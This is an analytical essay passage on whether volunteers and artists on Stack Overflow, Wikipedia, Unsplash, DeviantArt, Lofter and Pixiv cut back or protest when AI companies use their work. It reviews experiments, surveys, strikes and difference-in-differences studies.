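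The outsiders in this experiment were losing money, and players could spare them those losses by acting selfishly, so the results are weak evidence about envy of a company's profits. They do suggest that distance weakens concern about what happens to outsiders. Volunteers might feel the same distance from an AI company, though they see its products all day and its valuation in the news.

*Donations to increase productivity in public good production* (Struwe, Blanco and Walker, 2023) reports another experiment, in which outsiders could give something back. It put 968 people online into groups of eight. Four could give to a project that benefited all eight, and the other four, the outsiders, could make payments to support them. In some groups the payments raised the project's return per token from 0.4 to as much as 0.8. Most groups of outsiders paid enough to raise the return, but the givers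 gave only about as much as people whose return the experimenters had set at the same level. So the givers responded to the value of the project rather than to the outsiders' generosity.

*Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports a related result from five experiments in which 900 people chose between two projects. In the first experiment, people gave more to the project that paid everyone equally than to the one that paid some members more. Those who gained more were fellow members, but the finding suggests that unequal gains may matter most when volunteers can easily take their help elsewhere.

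In all these games, the experimenter assigned ordinary participants to be the outsiders, so nobody could blame them for their windfall. An AI company chooses to copy the work, and volunteers may resent that choice more than they would resent luck. On the other hand, players knew exactly what their gifts did for the outsiders, while an editor doesn't know how much money a company makes from their articles.

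### Helping a company that profits

Some evidence comes from people deciding whether to help real or realistic companies. Threadless sells T-shirts designed by members of the public. One user complained that a winning designer got $1,500 while the founders might take $450,000 in sales. Franke, Keinz and Klausberger (2013), in *Does This Sound Like a Fair Deal?*, tested whether a sense of unfairness like this puts people off contributing.

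Researchers asked 711 students at German and Austrian design schools to read the terms of a contest run by an invented lamp company. Some read that the company had made huge profits from outsiders' designs, and others that it had made hardly any. The terms also differed on whether the company would print the designer's name on the lamp, and on whether it would return the rights after 180 days or keep them permanently. The students then rated how fair the deal seemed and how likely they were to submit a design.

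Students who expected a fair deal were more willing to take part, even after Franke and colleagues controlled for the students' expected gain. But expected gain mattered nearly four times as much as a fair division between the company and the designers. The rights had the clearest effect on how fair that division seemed. The company's profit had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Combining the published estimates suggests that news of huge profits, by making the deal seem less fair, lowered students' willingness by about 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A similar calculation for the rights gives an effect of less than 0.1 points.

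These averages hide large differences between people. Among the quarter of students who had taken part in such contests before, fairness had no measurable effect on willingness. Franke and colleagues suspect that people who care about fairness tend never to join, so studies of existing contributors miss them. Among the tenth of students who rated their design skills highest, fairness mattered at least as much as personal gain, though this group had only about 70 people. In a second study, with 182 young internet users and an imaginary contest run by Apple, fairness again mattered, but less than personal gain.

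If contributors to open knowledge communities are selected in the same way, most current editors could tolerate commercial reuse when they joined, which would make them less likely to leave over a company's profit. But they joined before companies used their text to train chatbots, so the selection is weak evidence of whether they accept this new kind of reuse. A company's profit could also discourage people who might have joined, and that loss would be hard to notice.

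Franke and colleagues also think that fairness matters less when a contribution is small or its value is hard to trace. A corrected comma in a Wikipedia article is an example. A long, signed Stack Overflow answer is more like the lamp designs in their study. They measured only what people said they would do, not actual submissions.

Biobanks, which collect blood or tissue samples for medical research, are a closer comparison because donors give to a shared resource without pay. In *Public Opinion about the Importance of Privacy in Biobank Research* (2009), David Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 4,659 American adults. About 92% would let academic researchers use their data, 80% would let government researchers, and 75% would let industry researchers. In 2015, Christine Critchley, Dianne Nicol and Margaret Otlowski published an experiment run within a telephone survey of Australians. People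 trusted a biobank less, and were less willing to take part, when private companies ran it or had access to it.

A good share of potential donors therefore have reservations about companies, but most of those who would help a university would help a company too. The others may be worried about what happens to their data rather than about profit. A company might pass someone's genetic data to an insurer or lose it to hackers, but those risks don't apply to a Wikipedia article about a village church. Wikipedia's editors have less reason to be wary, although some distrust what AI companies will do with their influence.

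Outsiders may easily overlook unfairness to volunteers. In *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation* (2020), Jae Yun Kim and colleagues asked people to judge employers who gave workers demeaning tasks or expected them to work extra hours without pay. People found this more acceptable when they thought the worker was passionate about the job. They assumed that passionate workers would have volunteered anyway and that the work was its own reward.

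Volunteers are known for loving what they do, so executives, journalists and readers may all assume that the work is its own reward. This is partly correct, since editors rate fun highly. But enjoying a task doesn't make every use of it fair, just as interns' love of medicine doesn't make their hours fair. Kim and colleagues studied observers rather than workers, so their results can explain why a company might not see a problem, but not whether volunteers do.

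### Whether contributors see reuse as taking

Premise 2 of the argument from reciprocity is that contributors see AI companies' use of their work as taking without return. Some clearly do. Al-Kaswan and Izadi describe developers who complained on social media that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reproduced their code without credit or with the wrong author's name, and a lawsuit that followed. Many Stack Overflow users also objected when the site made agreements with AI companies. Academic critics such as Williams make the same complaint, but they are making their own argument, not reporting what contributors think.

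Other contributors see it differently. HaeB defends, on principle, outsiders' right to copy Wikipedia for any purpose, including AI training. Many editors have probably never thought about the question, and so don't resent the copying.

The experiments suggest who is likely to feel used. A company's wealth alone seems to bother people only a little, and mostly when they compare themselves with the company. Losing control of the work bothered the design students more. On this evidence, resentment should be most common among programmers who chose a share-alike licence and people whose names appear beside their work, and least common among occasional editors of Wikipedia. Premise 2 is therefore true of some contributors, more likely those who attached conditions to their contributions. Public complaints can't show how large this group is, because they come from people who care enough to complain.

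## How contributors withdraw

Contributors withdraw when they cut back or leave because of how others treat their help. A programmer who stops answering questions on Stack Overflow because a new job fills their evenings has not withdrawn in this sense.

### Forms of withdrawal

The main forms often overlap, since a striker may also spoil old posts and later leave.

| Form | What the contributor does | What the community loses |
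|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Gives fewer hours or takes less care | Part of the person's future work |
| Leaving | Stops altogether | All of the person's future work |
| Withholding or locking | Keeps new work private, or publishes it on terms that forbid some uses | New work, or the freedom to reuse it |
| Striking | Stops work together with others to win a demand | Work during the strike |
| Defacing | Deletes or spoils their own past work | Past work, unless someone restores it |
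| Forking | Copies the whole project and starts a rival | People, but not the text or code |

Moving to another site is hard to classify as withdrawal. A programmer who leaves Stack Overflow but writes just as many answers on a site run by volunteers has withdrawn from one host while still helping people who need answers. AI companies can usually copy the new site too.

Locking up their work is harder for volunteers than for authors who keep their copyright. For *Don't train your model on my novel*, Brown, Lamb and Byl checked the copyright pages of recent books on sale at Amazon's Canadian site and found notices forbidding AI training in 29 of 187 bestsellers and 13 of 77 new releases. The notices probably add no protection beyond copyright, but they show developers what the author wants. A Wikipedia editor can't attach one, because the site accepts text only under its open licence.

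### Who protests, who leaves and who stays

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choices of dissatisfied people in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving, as customers do when they change brands. Voice means trying to improve things by complaining, voting or organising. Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people in a group they could leave and makes them more likely to speak up. Easy exit can weaken voice. When parents who dislike a public school move their children to a private one, the school loses the people who would have pressed hardest for improvement.

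The political theorist Brian Barry objected that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, and that people can do both or neither. In an open knowledge community, this gives four kinds of response:

| | Speaks up | Keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | Complains, negotiates or joins a strike | Carries on, or does a little less |
| **Leaves** | Announces the departure or helps start a fork | Stops logging in |

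A longtime member of Stack Overflow who leaves gives up a reputation score, the privileges that come with it and the company of people they know, while someone who has posted twice gives up almost nothing. Committed contributors should therefore be more likely to protest before they leave, and occasional ones to leave without telling anyone. People who edit for fun or need the site for their own work may stay even if they agree with the protesters.

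Contributors can threaten to leave only if they have somewhere to go. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) uses Hirschman's theory of exit and voice to explain a strike at Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Hirschman placed strikes between voice and exit because strikers stop working, like people who leave, but do so to be heard and usually mean to come back.

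### Broken psychological contracts

Two volunteers can react differently to the same decision because they expected different things. Psychologists call a person's beliefs about what they and an organisation owe each other a psychological contract, even if the organisation never made an explicit promise. A breach is the belief that the organisation has not kept its side. *Volunteers' psychological contracts* (Cleveland et al., 2025) found that the 72 volunteers it studied expected collective commitment and shared values.

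Starnes, in *An Analysis of Psychological Contracts in Volunteerism* (2007), surveyed 85 volunteers in Alabama twice, six months apart. The first survey asked how far their organisations had promised them 12 benefits, such as learning or public recognition, and the second asked how far the organisations had delivered them. Starnes counted a breach when a volunteer's total score fell between the surveys, as it did for 36 people. These 36 gave fewer hours than the others but did not plan to leave any sooner. They rated their own work slightly higher, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

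If that pattern is general, a broken promise makes people slow down before it makes them leave, and an organisation that counts only resignations will miss the slowdown. But the evidence is thin. Breaches accounted for only about 6.5% of the variation in hours, and the result was barely statistically significant. Starnes also compared the hours people reported in the second survey, so the disappointed volunteers may have been giving less all along. In *Should I Stay, or Should I Go Now?*, a study of 32 interviews with volunteers at not-for-profit camping organisations, broken psychological contracts seemed central to whether people continued.

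Contributors may react more strongly when their own platform sells access to their work than when an AI company copies it without asking. They have worked with the platform for years and have firm ideas about what it owes them, whereas most have no dealings with the AI company, which has usually promised them nothing.

### The Stack Overflow strike of 2023

Soon after ChatGPT came out, newcomers began posting its answers on Stack Overflow, often unchecked, to collect reputation points. Moderators, volunteers elected by other users, banned such answers. The ban received a net 5,249 upvotes, the highest score ever on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing policy.

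On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop suspending people for posts that looked machine-written. The next day it published a policy that differed from these instructions. Moderators planned a response on the chat service Discord and announced a strike on 5 June. Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) report in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* that 125 moderators signed the strike letter. They stopped closing unsuitable questions and handling reports of bad posts, and many ordinary users stopped asking, answering and voting.

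The dispute soon widened to the data dump, a free copy of the network's questions and answers that the company normally updated every three months. The June 2023 edition did not appear. DevClass (2023) quoted an employee who said the company had stopped the dump until it could "put guardrails in place" against organisations that wanted to profit from the community's work. The strikers then also demanded the dump's return.

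The strikers wanted the data dump restored, even though it let AI companies take everything at once for free, so the strike is hard to explain as a protest against AI training. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that many people had understood why the company wanted to make money from commercial users, but saw closing the data to researchers and others as a serious violation. In terms of reciprocity, these volunteers objected less to free riders than to their host restricting access to a public good.

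Wu and colleagues, who analysed 2,070 messages and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and staff, trace the strike mainly to older quarrels over who ran the site. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator, Monica, without warning or a clear reason, and several other moderators resigned in protest. One interviewee thought that the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. Some contributors also felt that AI companies had taken their work without return. A moderator of 13 years complained that contributors had supplied data for 15 years and "now we are not even mentioned". Others pointed out that the licence requires credit.

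Nearly all the interviewees had been active for at least five years, so their accounts show what mattered to the core of the community. Newer users may have joined the strike for other reasons. One interviewee learned about Monica only by following links from the strike announcement, and then decided to support the strike.

The strike gave the company a practical reason to negotiate, because reports pile up within days on a site as busy as Stack Overflow and few people have the power to deal with them. The two sides announced an agreement on 2 August. In polls on Discord, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end it and other users voted 130 to 7. The strike ended on 7 August.

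Moderators could again remove posts that showed one strong sign of machine writing or several weaker ones. DevClass (2023) reported in August that the company had also promised to keep publishing the data dump and to improve its dealings with moderators. The company kept the option of charging language model developers for access, which some users thought improper for work under an open licence.

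The agreement did not restore everyone's trust. Some strikers spent more time on their own blogs or other projects. Others moved to Codidact, a question-and-answer site that former Stack Exchange users had begun building after the Monica affair. A few had used both sites since 2019 and left Stack Exchange for good only in 2023, some adding "moved to Codidact" to their usernames. But Codidact was small, and its volunteers struggled to coordinate across time zones. One person who had moved told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

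Those who stayed were not necessarily content. One wrote that people didn't answer questions in such a careful and organised way anywhere else. Others copied the data dump and shared it directly between their own computers so that the company could not make it disappear. This was also a protest, but it made the volunteers' work easier for everyone to get, including AI companies.

### The OpenAI partnership and the spoiled answers

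The next revolt did concern AI companies' use of contributors' work. On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow (2024) announced that OpenAI would use Stack Overflow's data service to improve OpenAI's models and would credit the Stack Overflow community in ChatGPT. In return, Stack Overflow would use OpenAI's models in its products. Stack Overflow presented the deal as a way to fund features for the community.

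Some users tried to delete their answers or turn them into nonsense. Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* describes a user named Ben, who replaced his most successful answers with a protest message after the site would not let him delete them. Moderators restored the text within an hour and suspended him for seven days. Others changed their usernames to say that they no longer fed AI.

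The protesters took up some of the moderators' time but probably did OpenAI no harm. Anyone with an old copy of the data dump already had the answers, and the site keeps earlier versions of edited posts. Until someone restored an answer, its absence was most likely to affect programmers looking for help.

According to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. The Tom's Hardware headline suggests a larger protest, but both descriptions may be fair. Most of the 100 million only read the site and had no answers to spoil. A few hundred protesters matter much more if each wrote thousands of good answers, and Chandrasekar's figure leaves out anyone who was equally annoyed but just stopped writing.

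Scholtz and colleagues studied how users responded to four announcements about AI on the company's discussion pages. Users can vote for or against an announcement, and its net score is the votes in favour minus the votes against.

| Announcement | Views | Net score | Net votes against per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 | 19 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 | 18 |
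| ChatGPT integration | 23,820 | −216 | 9 |
| 2025 developer survey | 13,306 | −131 | 10 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the OpenAI announcement was no more unpopular with its readers than the Google one, although about twice as many people saw it. Both deals drew roughly double the opposition of the other announcements, which did not involve giving a large company access to the answers.

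The researchers found 328 comments, questions and answers responding to these announcements and closely analysed 81 of them, choosing posts by users with more than 1,000 reputation points, about 9% of active users. The main themes were attribution, compensation, autonomy, trust and representation. Almost all reactions were negative, including 98% of those on attribution and 99% of those on compensation. One commenter complained of "literally curating Google's data set for free". Others wanted a veto over the partnerships or thought the company had stopped listening.

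These percentages describe a small and unusual group. People who read policy announcements care more than most about how the site is run, and the researchers chose experienced contributors because they were influential. The results can help identify what committed users resent, but they can't be used to estimate how many users resent it. Scholtz and colleagues warn that their method cannot show cause across the platform. They describe the fall in participation under the heading "Mass Exit of Contributors", but did not follow the commenters to see whether they left. The number of questions was also falling for other reasons.

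The two revolts provide different evidence about premise 3, that contributors who feel used contribute less. In 2023 a large group stopped work, mainly over the company's control of the site, and most went back. In 2024 the complaint was much closer to others reusing contributors' work and giving nothing back, but the visible protest was smaller, and contributors destroyed past work instead of withholding new work. Together the revolts show that some contributors withdraw over how a host treats them, and that a few will spoil their own answers over an AI deal.

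### Copying the project to start a rival

A fork lets contributors leave without abandoning what they have made. The Spanish-speaking editors who left Wikipedia in February 2002 started the Enciclopedia Libre, which the University of Seville hosted. They feared that Wikipedia would carry advertisements, and they disliked decisions made in English on their behalf. For a time the fork grew faster than the Spanish Wikipedia, which overtook it again around 2004.

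Three forks of commercial software began differently, each after a company switched its program from an open licence to one that restricted competitors. Elastic changed the licence of Elasticsearch, a search engine, in 2021, complaining that Amazon sold the software as a service without cooperating. Amazon then launched a fork, OpenSearch. HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computers, in 2023, and companies whose products depended on it started OpenTofu. When the company Redis changed the licence of its database, also called Redis, in March 2024, several of the database's maintainers set up Valkey within days, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

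All three forks survived. Dawn Foster, who researches open-source communities, found that their contributors came from a wider range of organisations than those of the original programs, especially when an independent foundation ran the fork. Redis lost almost all its regular contributors from outside the company, while Terraform had few such contributors to begin with. Elastic and Redis later offered an open licence again alongside their other terms.

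These cases are weak evidence about volunteers, because most of the people who moved were paid engineers whose employers wanted the software to stay open. They do show that reuse without return can lead the owner, rather than the contributors, to withdraw something. Elastic thought Amazon was taking too much and closed its licence. Contributors then objected, much as Stack Exchange's moderators objected to losing the data dump.

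A group can also split without a quarrel. The Community Data Science Collective's *Exit, Voice, and Fork* describes a chat group of 81 international graduate students that went quiet after its members formed smaller groups for Brazilians, women and others. Anyone counting messages in the original group would have seen a collapse, although the students had only moved their conversations.

### iNaturalist and Mozilla's Japanese volunteers

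Users of iNaturalist post photographs of wild plants and animals, and other users identify the species. In June 2025 the nonprofit that runs the site announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's charitable arm to build an AI tool that would explain how to tell species apart. Many users objected to Google's involvement, to the energy that AI uses and to the mistakes the tool might write. Some said they would delete their accounts, and some did. Staff replied that Google would get no special access to users' data, promised to consult the community, and kept the grant.

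Google was giving money to iNaturalist, so users had less reason to complain of free riding than of being left out of the decision. Their threats were also more serious than those on Stack Overflow, because deleting an iNaturalist account removes its owner's sightings and identifications. Scientists use these to map where species live, so a protest by a few expert identifiers could do real damage to the records.

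Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, relies partly on volunteers to translate its help pages. In October 2025 it introduced a bot that translated pages into Japanese and replaced the volunteers' versions. In early November the leader of the Japanese group, who had contributed for more than 20 years, resigned and declared the group's work over. He said the bot had ignored the group's guidelines and overwritten more than 300 articles, and he forbade Mozilla to train AI on his translations. A Mozilla employee apologised for how the leader felt and offered him a call.

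The bot had taken over the translation, so he had little left to withdraw except his experience of checking it. Losing such a person may matter more than losing the pages he would have translated, since somebody has to notice the bot's mistakes. The dispute also fits the psychological contract better than it fits reciprocity, because after two decades he expected Mozilla to ask before replacing the group's work, and it did not.

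### Data strikes

A data strike is a refusal to supply data to a company in order to make its models worse. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against film recommendation systems and found that they could be effective, but that organisers would face difficult trade-offs. These systems depend on data about what their current users like, which a company cannot easily get elsewhere, whereas text is easier to replace.

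How many writers would have to join a strike depends on how quickly a model improves with more text. Suppose its error rate falls by 5% each time the developer doubles the amount of text, a slow gain of the kind researchers have measured in language models. If strikers could remove a random share of all the text, including what they wrote in the past, the effect would be as follows.

| Share of text removed | Rise in the error rate |
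|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 41% |

Removing nine-tenths of the text would raise the error rate by about a fifth. Strikers would have less effect than this, because they cannot remove past work from copies that companies already have. If a site has collected the same amount of text each year for 15 years and every contributor stops for the sixteenth, the developer has fifteen-sixteenths of the text it would have had, and the error rate is about 0.5% higher.

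A strike could work in some subjects, though the averages don't show this. If ten people write nearly everything about a new programming tool and all of them stop, a model has almost nothing to learn from. Strikers have the most power over information that is recent, specialised and hard to get any other way.

By late 2026, programmers have less power over AI developers when they withhold their work. Developers train models on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a computer can check. A coding agent can read a new tool's documentation, run the tool and learn from the error messages, which gives it much of the information people used to post on Stack Overflow. Models still depend on people for facts no computer can work out, such as which birds nested on a lake this spring or what happened at a village meeting. New human text therefore matters more for keeping models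 informed than for improving their general ability, and a single published account may be enough to supply a fact.

Companies still see some value in human answers. When Stack Overflow renamed its data-licensing business in July 2025, it listed OpenAI and Google Cloud among its partners. But a strike by the people who write the answers would hurt the programmers who depend on the site before it hurt those companies, just as a player who stops contributing in protest in a public goods game leaves the other contributors worse off. Some of those programmers would turn to a chatbot instead.

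### Why protest is a poor measure of lost contributions

Protests are easy to count, but the people who take part differ from those who leave quietly. Organising a strike takes time and a belief that the site is worth saving. The Stack Exchange moderators voted overwhelmingly to go back to work, so counting the 125 signatures would overstate how many the site lost for good. The volunteers in Starnes's survey gave fewer hours but still planned to stay, and on Wikipedia nobody would have noticed this kind of withdrawal.

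Some people resent AI training but see no point in acting. Sarah Gilbert, who moderates a forum on Reddit and studies online communities at Cornell University, told ABC News that a larger part of the population "just kind of feels helpless". Many others don't know that companies use their posts. If they find out later, some may stop contributing without joining any protest. People who decide never to start contributing leave no record of that decision.

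The damage protesters do is also a poor measure of the work they withhold. Ben's protest message lasted less than an hour, but he might have written answers for the next five years, or written none. Researchers need to know what each person contributed before and after learning how companies would use their work. They also need to compare these people with similar contributors whose work the companies did not use, since many people would have stopped contributing anyway.

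## Do contributors stop when their work becomes AI training data?

In 2020 Unsplash gave AI developers the pictures of some of its photographers but not others, and economists compared what the two groups did next. Other researchers have made similar comparisons among artists on the art-sharing sites DeviantArt, Lofter and Pixiv. In all four cases the researchers concluded that the affected contributors posted less. The reason is harder to establish, because many of them had reason to fear losing customers to AI as well as having their pictures used to train it.

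### Difference-in-differences

These studies all use versions of difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. For example, if a company trained a model on some photographers' pictures, researchers could count monthly uploads before and after the training, both for those photographers and for similar ones whose pictures weren't used.

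| Photographers | Uploads before | Uploads after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company used their pictures | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Company did not use their pictures | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The affected photographers' monthly uploads fell from 10 to 6. The training can't explain the whole drop, because the other photographers' uploads fell by 1, possibly due to winter or a new rival site. The method assumes that without the training the affected group's uploads would also have fallen by 1, to 9. The estimated effect is therefore a loss of 3 uploads a month, or a third of the expected 9.

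Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the two groups' contributions rose and fell together before the training, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. The assumption fails if something else affects only one group at the same time. The estimate can also be too small, because photographers whose pictures the company did not use may hear about the training and cut back too.

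### The Unsplash photographers

Unsplash released 25,000 images in the summer of 2020 and allowed companies to train commercial AI systems on them. It did not pay the photographers or let them opt out. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), by Christian Peukert and four colleagues, compares 8,298 photographers who had pictures in the dataset with 3,754 similar photographers who had none. Unsplash picked the pictures with a database query, so photographers could not choose their group.

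The release is a good test of premise 3 because Unsplash's photographers had already licensed their pictures for commercial reuse but may not have expected them to be used to train AI.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Peukert and colleagues estimate that the affected photographers uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month than they otherwise would have. Professionals cut back more than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the dataset cut back more than people with one. Esade, a business school where one of the researchers works, reports in its summary *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* that the reduction in uploads grew after August 2022, when image generators such as Stable Diffusion became widely available. Over three years, the dataset's release also made new pictures on the site about 4% less varied.

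Peukert and colleagues then estimated how many new pictures Unsplash would lose if it released its whole catalogue to AI developers. The paper's introduction gives the loss as half, but the calculation later in the paper gives 39%. Both figures assume that photographers would react to a release of the whole catalogue as they did to a release of 25,000 images.

### Problems with the Unsplash figures

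Before the release, the affected photographers uploaded an average of 3.44 pictures a month, and the comparison group uploaded 1.33. People who upload more pictures are more likely to be picked, so the query mostly found the site's busiest people. They may also have been at the height of their enthusiasm and due to slow down anyway. Esade reports that the two groups behaved similarly before the release, but they uploaded such different amounts that this can only refer to the trend.

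Unequal starting points also distort the result. Suppose the training had no effect, and both groups lost interest and halved their uploads. The affected photographers would fall from 3.44 to 1.72 and the others from 1.33 to 0.67. A researcher who subtracted as in the example above would expect the affected group to also lose 0.67 and end at 2.77. Their actual figure would be 1.05 lower, which would look like a 38% fall due to AI training.

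A Poisson model, a standard method for counts such as monthly uploads, avoids this problem by comparing percentage changes. The one in Peukert and colleagues' appendix finds no effect across all users, but a fall of about 16% to 18% when it excludes the 5% to 10% who uploaded the most. Heavy uploaders strongly affect the results of such a model, so either they did not cut back or their uploads varied too much to tell. A fall of about a sixth among everyone else is a safer estimate than 40%. The prediction about the whole catalogue is weaker still, because the total supply of new pictures depends on the heavy uploaders.

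Few photographers seem to have left in anger. The share who closed their accounts differs by less than one percentage point between the groups, and the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which share is higher. Pictures in the dataset were slightly more likely to stay on the site than other pictures. Photographers had little to gain by deleting a picture, because it would have stayed in copies of the dataset. The volunteers in Starnes's survey similarly gave fewer hours but did not plan to leave.

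Peukert and colleagues also checked whether the photographers had moved their work to Instagram, and found no significant change there. This suggests that the photographers were reacting to Unsplash rather than losing interest in photography. But the check covers only 1,084 people and the 20 latest posts of each. For someone who posts every day, 20 posts cover only about three weeks, so the check provides little evidence of what such people did in 2020.

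Nobody asked the photographers why they uploaded less, or whether they knew that their pictures were in the dataset.

### The DeviantArt image generator

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt, an online gallery with tens of millions of members, launched an image generator called DreamUp. By default, the site included all the art its members had posted in DreamUp's training data. Many artists closed their accounts or stopped posting, and some wrote that AI had stolen their work. Two days later DeviantArt changed the default to exclude artists' work unless they opted in. The complaints continued, and in January 2023 artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies.

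Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, studied artists whose work DeviantArt had featured before 2021. The affected group was 4,388 digital artists, who draw with software such as Photoshop. Because image generators can easily produce digital paintings but can't make physical objects, the comparison group was 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls by hand and post photographs of them. Lin left out artists who posted AI-made pictures, whose output rose sharply.

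Lin estimates that digital artists posted 21% fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. The average digital artist had posted 1.43 works a month, so the loss is about one work every three months. The margin of error is wide, from about 6% to 34%, and a simpler model gives a fall of 12%, which could be due to chance. The craft artists also posted slightly more after the launch, which accounts for part of the gap. But some artists had closed their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true loss may be larger.

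Of these artists, 1,467 also had professional or business accounts on Instagram. Compared with craft artists, the digital artists among them posted 24% less on DeviantArt and 6% less on Instagram, though the Instagram difference was not statistically significant. Lin concludes that they kept making art but stopped posting some of it on DeviantArt. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only 170 craft artists, and the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 18% on Instagram.

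Lin found no sign that artists held back their best work, or that the best artists withheld more than others. AI-made pictures did not seem to be drawing viewers away either, since digital artists' new works got about as many views and downloads as before.

### Lofter's two-day experiment

Lofter, a Chinese site popular with fan artists, launched a tool for generating profile pictures on 6 March 2023. Artists protested, and Lofter removed it on 8 March. The company said it had trained the tool on open data and had not used its members' work.

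*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (2026), by Hongxian Huang, Runshan Fu and Anindya Ghose, examines what Lofter's artists did after the launch. The launch affected everyone on the site at once, so the researchers compared artists with people who had joined three to seven months earlier, at the same point in their membership. For an artist who joined in March 2022, the comparison group had joined between August and December 2021 and reached its thirteenth month before the launch.

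Poisson estimates in the online appendix to *Platform AI Policies* imply that uploads were 23% lower than expected in the first month and about 45% lower in each of the next two. Uploads were still lower than expected in the sixth month, long after the tool had gone.

Other changes affecting Lofter's artists that spring could be mistaken for an effect of the tool. To check for this, the researchers compared each month with the same month in 2022 and again found a fall. They also studied Graffiti Kingdom, a Chinese drawing site that banned AI-made images on 22 February 2023. Uploads there rose after the ban, which makes a general decline among Chinese artists less likely. But the rise was smaller and had disappeared by the third month in some of the models.

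Huang and colleagues conclude that artists reacted more to what each site's policy signaled about its commitment to human artists than to the tool itself. Artists who had large followings, also used other sites or disliked AI cut back the most. The researchers used a language model to sort artists' complaints and found three main ones: AI would replace them, its pictures were poor, and it infringed copyright. Only the copyright complaint concerns the use of their work.

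Lofter's artists may not have believed the company's statement about training. Even so, their reaction looks more like a response to a broken psychological contract than to free riding, because they cut back their activity on a site that had disappointed them, whether or not it had taken their work.

### Pixiv and competition from outside

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style drawings, around the launch of an AI tool that Pixiv had no part in. An American company launched the tool, the NovelAI Image Generator, on 3 October 2022, and it was unusually good at this style. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-made, compared with 4% of comics. Comics are harder for AI tools because a character has to look the same from panel to panel.

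Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, excluding people who posted AI-made work. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1%, and by 14.3% among those who linked to sites where they sold their work. Viewers bookmarked their new drawings less often than before. The fall was steepest among people who drew characters that many AI users had taken up.

The data cover every post on the site, so the study includes hobbyists as well as popular artists. The most prolific 1% cut back by far the most. Kim and colleagues therefore argue that studies of successful artists may overstate the effect on everyone else, and they count the Unsplash and DeviantArt studies among these. Their argument fits DeviantArt, where Lin studied only featured artists, better than Unsplash, where the Poisson model shows an effect only when the heaviest uploaders are excluded.

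### Grievance or fear of competition

Contributors who cut back may resent that someone used their work and gave nothing back, or they may fear a machine that can do the same work. The argument from reciprocity depends on resentment being the motive. An artist who would post less even if AI companies paid and credited everyone fairly is responding more to competition than to feeling exploited.

| Site | Whose work the AI developers could use | Who faced competition from AI | Estimated fall in posts |
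|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | The affected photographers' | Both groups | 40%, or between none and 18% in the Poisson model |
| DeviantArt | Both groups', by default | Mainly digital artists | 21% |
| Lofter | Nobody's, according to Lofter | Everyone, but not from Lofter's own tool after two days | 23%, then about 45% |
| Pixiv | Outside the study | Mainly illustrators | 10% |

Only the Unsplash study compares people whose work went into a dataset with people whose work did not. An image generator competes with every photographer, whichever pictures its developers trained on, so competition should have affected both groups about equally. The difference between the groups is therefore some evidence of resentment. But the photographers whose work went into the dataset uploaded far more, and may have included more people who hoped to make money from photography and so had more to lose from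 competition.

Peukert and colleagues favour economic interest as the explanation. They point to the stronger reaction among professionals and among people with several pictures in the dataset. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash's later paid service, which keeps its pictures out of AI training. Resentment could also explain these findings. A professional with ten pictures in the dataset has more to resent than an amateur with one, and someone who objects to AI training would like a service that forbids it, even if it paid badly.

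Withholding pictures also does little to protect a photographer's income, since a model trained on millions of images is no worse without a few dozen of them. Self-interest is a more plausible explanation if photographers stop giving pictures away because they hope to sell them to AI developers one day.

The timing also doesn't show whether photographers cut back because they feared competition from AI or because they objected to the use of their work. In 2020 no widely available tool could produce a photograph on request, so anyone who cut back then had little competition to fear. The gap grew in 2022, when such tools arrived. But artists' complaints about AI training also became well known that year, and some photographers may only then have understood what Unsplash had released.

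On DeviantArt, the default setting covered craft artists' photographs as well as digital artists' drawings. If artists had objected only to the use of their work, both groups should have cut back, and Lin's comparison would have found little difference. The groups differ in that a generator could imitate the digital artists. The Instagram result suggests instead that artists objected to the use of their work, because AI competes with them wherever they post, yet the fall seems to have been confined to the site that changed its rules. Still, someone afraid of imitation would also avoid a site known to hand over its members' pictures.

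Lin's explanation has shifted. The 2024 paper mentions both fear of imitation and frustration at the theft of ideas. In slides for the same project, Lin (2025) first attributes the fall to "fear of future competition or anger", then concludes that it was fear of future competition. The slides show only that viewers had not yet turned away from the artists' work, which is not evidence against anger.

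The Pixiv study has the clearest evidence about competition. Fewer bookmarks meant fewer potential customers, and artists cut back most where AI-made drawings were most common. Resentment over training would not obviously produce that pattern. The gap between DeviantArt's 21% and Pixiv's 10% is not a measure of anger, because Lin studied artists good enough for the site to feature, while Kim and colleagues studied everyone.

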